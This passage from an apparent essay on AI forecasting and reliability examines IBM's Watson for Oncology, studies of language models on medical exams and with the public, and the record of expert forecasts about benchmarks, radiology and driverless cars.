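IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the program listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient.

A STAT investigation from September 2017, available in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the product's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The program also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to display beside a recommendation. It therefore chose its answers differently from the quiz winner of the same name, so the television victory was little evidence of how good its advice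 would be.

The shared name misled even people close to the product. A surgeon at a Florida hospital that used it told patients it was like "a worldwide consultation". When STAT asked about bias towards one hospital's practices, the head of IBM's health division said the sheer amount of data removed it. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

STAT's reporters also sat in on a training session about bladder cancer. Three specialists had to decide what Watson should recommend when a tumour remained after six rounds of chemotherapy. Surgery seldom cured such patients, and there was little evidence for any other treatment. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," one of them said, but they had to pick a colour. The quiz system had learned to estimate how likely its answers were to be right from thousands of clues with known solutions. Nobody knew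 the best treatment for these patients, and the training did not use records of who had lived longer.

Taewoo Kang, a breast-cancer surgeon in South Korea, described a result of this arrangement. For patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, Watson sometimes recommended a type of drug that he normally used only when it had. It displayed a supporting study of patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. Kang couldn't find out why Watson had made the recommendation, whereas MYCIN could have printed the rule it had used.

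### What agreement with doctors measures

Most research on Watson for Oncology compared its recommendations with those of local doctors. A Danish hospital found agreement in only about 33% of cases and decided not to buy the system. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. At Manipal Hospitals in India, an oncologist said Watson matched the hospital's panel of 20 doctors for the vast majority of patients and took seconds instead of a week.

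These rates measure how closely a hospital's practice matches Memorial Sloan Kettering's. The same recommendation can count as a success in one country and a failure in another, even if it is equally good for the patient. The Danish doctors thought the system relied too heavily on American studies. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Doctors in Taiwan often gave lower doses to limit side effects.

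The strongest case for the product came from a hospital in Mongolia that employed no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Those suggestions reflected the preferences of leading New York specialists, which may well be better than a generalist's guess. But these doctors were also the least able to recognise a bad suggestion, and nobody had measured whether their patients did better.

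Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, rejected the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial first. He asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. Parachutes don't need one because their benefit is obvious, but the benefit of IBM's system was far from obvious, since Danish specialists rejected its advice two times in three.

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented in summer 2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. In one example, a patient was already bleeding severely and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, according to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018).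 Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, noted that no patients had been harmed.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed the errors to training on a few hypothetical cases and on the preferences of a few specialists. IBM had said that the recommendations were based on data from real patients. In January 2022, the company agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to an investment firm. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent roughly $4 billion buying health companies.

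### Which of these failures were brittleness?

A rough test for brittleness is whether a competent oncologist in Watson's position would have had the same trouble. She reads abbreviations and hurried notes every day, so Watson's difficulty with them was brittleness, caused by a distribution shift from edited text to hospital records. She would not give a drug that promotes bleeding to someone who was bleeding badly. If she moved from New York to Copenhagen, she would soon notice that her colleagues followed other guidelines and ask about them, whereas Watson's owners had to teach it the local practice.

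She also could not have used a records system she had no access to, or found patterns in data that hospitals had never pooled. The breaches of purchasing rules and the switch from one cancer to another were unrelated to the quality of the software.

MIT Technology Review argued that inflated claims and scarce data did more damage than the technology. That is probably right about the business, but it excuses the forecasts less, because anyone predicting a revolution in cancer care should have asked where the data would come from. The different causes also imply different predictions about later systems. A program that is better at language should read notes better, as today's language models do, but that won't make hospitals share their records or insurers pay for a drug. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician in San Francisco, told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that improving care was also a "social,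 clinical, policy, ethical, and institutional problem".

### Exam questions without the right answer

Language models revived hopes by passing medical exams. American doctors must pass a licensing exam, on which the pass mark is roughly 60%. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and the openly available Llama 2 could both reach that level on questions of this type. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* cites a score of 87.6% for GPT-4.

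Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested how much these scores depended on familiar patterns (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question, this option replaced "Reassurance", the right response to a patient. A clinician checked that the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of each question and wrote out their reasoning. The first two in the table are reasoning models.

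| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Net loss, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 26 |

The losses for the last four models are much too large to be due to chance. The evidence is less clear for DeepSeek-R1. Bedi and colleagues report its loss as statistically significant, but under the exact version of their test, a net loss of six answers would be significant only if no answer had changed from wrong to right.

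Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that truly reasoned should do equally well. But the altered version also requires a test-taker to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, including any that a reasonable doctor might defend. In the original, she could choose "Reassurance" because it fit the case better than the alternatives. Doctors would probably lose some points on the altered questions too, though it is hard to believe that they would lose nearly half their marks, as Llama did. The study did not test doctors, so it cannot show how much of the drop is due to brittleness.

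The reasoning models had smaller losses, which is consistent with the results from mathematics, where models that could reason before answering also did better on altered problems. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the table is a poor guide to current models.

Bedi and colleagues concluded that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% after such a change would be unreliable in a clinic, where unfamiliar cases are common. Their conclusion is sensible, but the altered exam is indirect evidence for it, because clinical cases do not come with a list of possible answers.

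### The same models with the public

Many people now put medical questions to chatbots. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether this helps them in a randomised study, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults short scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

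When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the control group. They chose the right action in at most 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 95% when they were given the full text. One reason was that people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion,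 and the participant agreed.

The larger drop came after the model had named the right condition. The model typically suggested wrong conditions too, and participants often chose those or forgot the right one. Using the middle of the range, the rate fell by about 25 points before the model mentioned a relevant condition and by about another 35 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

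Some of this was brittleness in the models. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would also have asked for details the participants left out, as doctors do with patients who don't know which symptoms matter. But when a participant read the right answer and wrote down another, the mistake was the participant's, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

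Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models simulating patients. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did. A company that tests its chatbot on simulated patients may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works with real people.

The participants were not ill. A real patient can answer questions that the scenario does not cover, and might read the reply more carefully. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but only a new trial with people could show whether that is enough.

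### Trials in which models helped

Google designed a system called AMIE to interview patients and ask follow-up questions. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed messages to either AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by text chat. Actors who have studied a case also give clearer answers than most patients. Still, the result suggests that a model trained to take a history can avoid some of the problems seen in the Oxford study.

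Doctors have also made better decisions with a model's help. Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. An earlier trial of diagnosis by the same group found almost no benefit, even though GPT-4 alone scored well above the doctors using it. In a trial in Pakistan, published in 2026, 58 doctors had 20 hours of training in using such tools. Those who then worked with GPT-4o scored about 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those without it.

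Such help can mislead doctors when the model is wrong. In another Pakistani trial, researchers put deliberate errors into half of a model's recommendations. Doctors who saw the errors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice, although both groups had similar training.

The largest test in ordinary practice took place at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. An OpenAI model checked clinicians' entries in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious mistake. The study, whose authors included OpenAI staff, covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

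| Study | Who gave the model the facts | Who acted on the answer | Measure | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | members of the public | the same people | naming a relevant condition | at most 34.5%, against 47.0% without |
| Google | actors, in reply to its questions | nobody | specialists' ratings | above doctors on 30 of 32 |
| Stanford, 2025 | doctors with written cases | the same doctors | marks for managing the case | 6.5 points higher |
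| Pakistan, 2026 | trained doctors with written cases | the same doctors | marks for diagnostic reasoning | 71%, against 43% without |
| Nairobi | clinicians, through their notes | the same clinicians | errors found by reviewers | 16% fewer in diagnosis |

In the successful trials, the model either asked for the facts or received them from someone who knew which ones mattered. Where people acted on the answer, they had the training to question it. This pattern fits the Oxford transcripts well, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that differences between users explain the results. A direct test would give the same cases and the same model to doctors and to the public.

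The measures also differ. Most of the gains are in scores for written answers, which do not necessarily lead to better health. Among real patients in Nairobi, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

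## The forecasting record as a whole: errors in both directions

Ginni Rometty's forecast for Watson, Minsky's 1970 forecast and Lenat's forecast for Cyc all failed. But famous failures can't show how often experts are wrong about AI, because people remember a forecast partly for how badly it turned out. A fair count needs forecasts gathered before the results were known.

### Were the early optimists typical?

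The deadlines for the best-known early forecasts passed long ago. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast expired in 1980, and Claude Shannon's forecast of ten or fifteen years expired by 1976. Marvin Minsky wrote in a 1967 textbook that within a generation, few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that deadline passed in 1997.

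All three were leading figures, but they are a tiny sample. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from the research group AI Impacts, covers public predictions about human-level AI and counts only six from before 1980. The people who made those six probably did expect AI sooner than later forecasters did. However, people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to write an article about it.

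In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Their answers divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Most of them were therefore far more cautious than Minsky, though their forecasts are rarely quoted. The 20-year forecasts were clearly wrong, and the 50-year period ended in 2022.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

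Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predicted dates differed considerably, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. If people give that answer whatever the year, the predicted date gets a year later every year, and we learn little about AI from it. A forecaster who names a date 20 years away also gets no feedback for 20 years, so she has little chance to improve.

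Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post with the same title, explaining that there had been a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant. Grace could find the mistake because the data were public. Her correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than non-experts, but doesn't show that they predict better.

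In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed a way to classify predictions and applied it to five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that all types of predictions should express more uncertainty.

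That is sensible advice, but five famous cases aren't enough to establish an error rate. The larger collection didn't help much in 2014 either, because a prediction made in 2000 about 2020, for example, could not yet be checked.

### Asking the researchers

Surveys avoid some of this selection by asking everyone in a defined group. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Their email did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to reply. They got 352 responses, or 21%.

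The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10 or 25 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves:

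F(t) = (1/N) Σ F_i(t)

Here F_i(t) is person i's probability that machines will have reached the milestone by year t, and N is the number of people. The published date is the year when the average, F, reaches 50%, which may not match anyone's own estimate. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% in 2040, although neither would have picked that year.

Respondents to the 2016 survey predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 45 years. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they predicted 122 years. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.

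The same gap appeared in the largest survey of this kind, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Their answers also depended on the question format. For all tasks, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave a date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave one 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

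Even the method of averaging forecasts can move a date by a decade. In the original analysis of the 2016 survey, respondents expected a machine to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) give 2059 for the same survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, probably because they combined the individual forecasts differently.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in late 2019, and the forecast date for the bestseller was 2034. They suggested that recent progress in language models might explain the change. But the overall forecast for human-level AI hardly moved. Among 49 people who had also answered in 2016, the forecast was 14 years later than it had been then, though with so few people this could easily be chance.

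The forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It had moved only one year earlier over the previous six years. The dates for 32 particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If the researchers had only been revising their estimates of specific abilities, the two changes should have been more alike. Conversation with a fluent program may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any single task. The survey data can't separate this effect from that of GPT-4 and the many other advances that came out in the same year.

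### How the 2016 milestones turned out

The 2016 survey also asked at least 24 people about each of 32 milestones. Respondents gave 20 of the milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Five milestones show how uneven the results have been.

| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, though not in that tournament |
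| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Robots shown in 2024 and 2025 could fold clothes, but much more slowly |
| Run telephone banking without annoying customers more than people do | about 2024 | Some banks use voice programs, but people still handle many calls |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | about 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays in 2023 |
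| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90 |

The forecast for the Putnam competition was about 25 years too late, though this is based on grading that DeepSeek arranged itself. In 2023, researchers still expected that a machine able to prove theorems publishable in leading journals was 22 years away, which already looks much too long.

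Telephone banking is harder to judge. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice program, then reversed the decision and apologised. One bank's mistake isn't conclusive, but it shows how a program can handle ordinary calls without being ready to replace staff.

The delays in automating laundry and banking have different causes. Folding a shirt takes dexterity, which Moravec described as hard for machines, while a telephone agent must handle whatever callers say. A failed forecast about laundry is therefore weak evidence that researchers overestimate how dependable language programs will be.

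### Scores that rose faster than forecast

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores machines would reach on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the scores for each June from 2022 to 2025, with a prize fund of $5,000 for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
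| MMLU: school and professional exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters made their predictions. Both the MATH and MMLU results fell outside their 90% confidence ranges. Google released the model behind the MATH score on the day the forecast came due, so a delay of one day would have made the forecasters look much better. They would still have been wrong about the pace, because they had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was aggressive.

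Of the four scores, only the one on deliberately altered images directly measures brittleness, and it was the only one to fall short of its forecast. Scores on ordinary tests rose faster than expected. However, the shortfall was within the forecasters' expected range and came from a single benchmark.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt suggested that experts do better when they write down probabilities for a contest than in casual conversation. He had only two questions to go on, but the results show that a forecaster surprised one year can adjust by the next.

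A larger test was a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
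| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General improvements in language models raised all four scores, so it is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake than four separate ones, though the specialists' mistake was smaller. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a probability of about 1 in 30,000 of seeing all of them, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500.

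In late 2025 the same institute asked a panel of experts about a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

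That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The standard error of that score is about 12 percentage points. The rules also counted the highest score on any set of problems, which favours a lucky result. The similar errors in forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad are stronger evidence of underestimation.

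### "Stop training radiologists"

Forecasts about working systems have often been wrong in the opposite direction, including some that were not influenced by fluent text. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

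He had good evidence about images. Neural networks had become much better at recognising objects in photographs, and a year later researchers at Stanford reported that a neural network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than radiologists. But such networks did less well on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

John Zech and colleagues showed this in *PLOS Medicine* in 2018. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, using about 158,000 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's hospitals. They scored each network by the chance that it would rate a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.93 on new images from those sources, but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

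The network could exploit a shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, and a network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. Details such as the metal markers that staff place beside the patient gave the hospital away. By Zech's counts, roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would therefore score

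0.92 × 0.80 + ½(0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

The first term covers pairs that the rule ranks correctly. The half covers pairs from the same source, which it ranks no better than chance. The rule is useless at a third hospital. The reading tests had the same problem, because new questions from the same collection could not reveal the shortcut.

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because of distribution shift, but also because they decide which scans a patient needs, compare new images with old ones, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 American programmes offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

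The forecast's direction has some support. By the end of 2025, American regulators had cleared about 1,000 AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast cancer screening detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Results published in January 2026 showed that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Radiologists still read the images, though, and the trial covered only one kind of scan in one country.

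In 2016, Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists, predicting that AI would outperform them within up to ten years. Those ten years have now passed. If hospitals had followed his advice, they would now be short of several years' worth of new radiologists.

### Driverless cars by 2020

Carmakers and journalists made a similar mistake about driving. In 2015 *The Guardian* told readers that they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

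As with Watson, some headlines went further than the forecast. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted 10 million "self-driving cars" by 2020, but the count included cars that needed a driver and could steer or brake for themselves in some conditions.

In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, so a forecast of "driverless cars somewhere by 2020" would have been correct. But most forecasters had meant cars that ordinary people could buy or call nearly anywhere, and that has not happened yet. By early 2026 Waymo was reporting more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers also report far fewer serious injuries per mile than for human drivers in the same places.

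The remaining problems often involve rare situations. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis.

Waymo had a less serious failure in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars could cross a junction with dead lights, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request for confirmation first. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and some cars blocked the road. A test with one broken traffic light would not have revealed this problem.

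Respondents to the 2016 survey were considerably more cautious than Ford or Musk. They expected machines to be able to outperform truck drivers by 2027, not 2020. In May 2025 Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without anyone driving, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. It is not yet clear how accurate the survey's forecast was.

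### Do experts underrate scores and overrate dependable use?

The cases suggest the hypothesis that experts underestimate how well machines will do on benchmarks and overestimate how dependable they will be in everyday use. Forecasts about MATH and the Olympiad were underestimates, while those about Watson, radiologists and driverless cars were overestimates.

The closest thing to a direct test is a set of 111 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, worked out

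u = F(x)

where x is the actual result and F(x) is the probability that forecasters had given to a result no higher than that. If forecasters have no bias, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they underestimate progress, it tends to be high.

Prieto found no overall bias across the questions. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, by an amount consistent with chance.

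This supports the first half of the hypothesis but is weak evidence for the second. The economic questions covered things like the market value of technology companies, which can rise without the companies' programs becoming dependable. Prieto doubted that he could learn much about AI from some of the other measures. The computing questions included some about the world's top supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a few months may depend on conference deadlines.

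A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 is evidence against both halves of the claim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
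| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty test cases may have held down the SWE-bench scores, since OpenAI found in a February 2026 audit that at least 82 of the 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The forecasters were far too low on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But someone who started from the right figure and assumed that revenue would triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

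Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not that it works dependably, since a firm may pay for a program whose mistakes its staff have to correct. But customers would probably not have increased their spending nearly fivefold in a year if the programs had been as useless outside tests as some critics believed.

The 421 forecasters were also unusual. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such forecasters should do well in a year of rapid progress. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less progress and gave forecasts that were too low. Whether "experts" underestimate benchmark scores therefore depends partly on who is surveyed.

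A more basic problem with comparing the two halves is that their forecasts came from different kinds of sources. Most of the benchmark forecasts come from contests and surveys, in which people gave probabilities and had no product to sell. Many of the famous forecasts about everyday use came from executives announcing products, or from single remarks on a stage. Executives might have been just as overoptimistic about benchmarks if anyone had asked them. The 2022 tournament also suggests that people overestimate practical technology outside AI. Its participants' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high.

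To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same people about scores and about dependable use, with clear rules for both. For example, they could ask what score a program will get on a set of chest X-rays by 2029, and what share of chest X-rays hospitals will let it report without a radiologist. None of the contests described here included such a pair of questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models wrote most of its first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised. The report similarly concludes that too few forecasts have come due to show which method to trust, although surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for general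 AI. Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who answer surveys and trade in markets follow the same news.

Accuracy over a few years also doesn't show who is right about the distant future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected general AI by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, but that forecast can't be scored yet.

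The best-known forecasts are the ones that failed most clearly. This is true of critics' forecasts too, since people repeat LeCun's prediction about a table more often than the many cautious doubts that turned out to be reasonable. In 2016, the year of Hinton's remark, 352 researchers forecast when machines would outperform people in surgery and other jobs. Few people remember their combined forecast for surgeons, which was 2053 and is still 27 years away.
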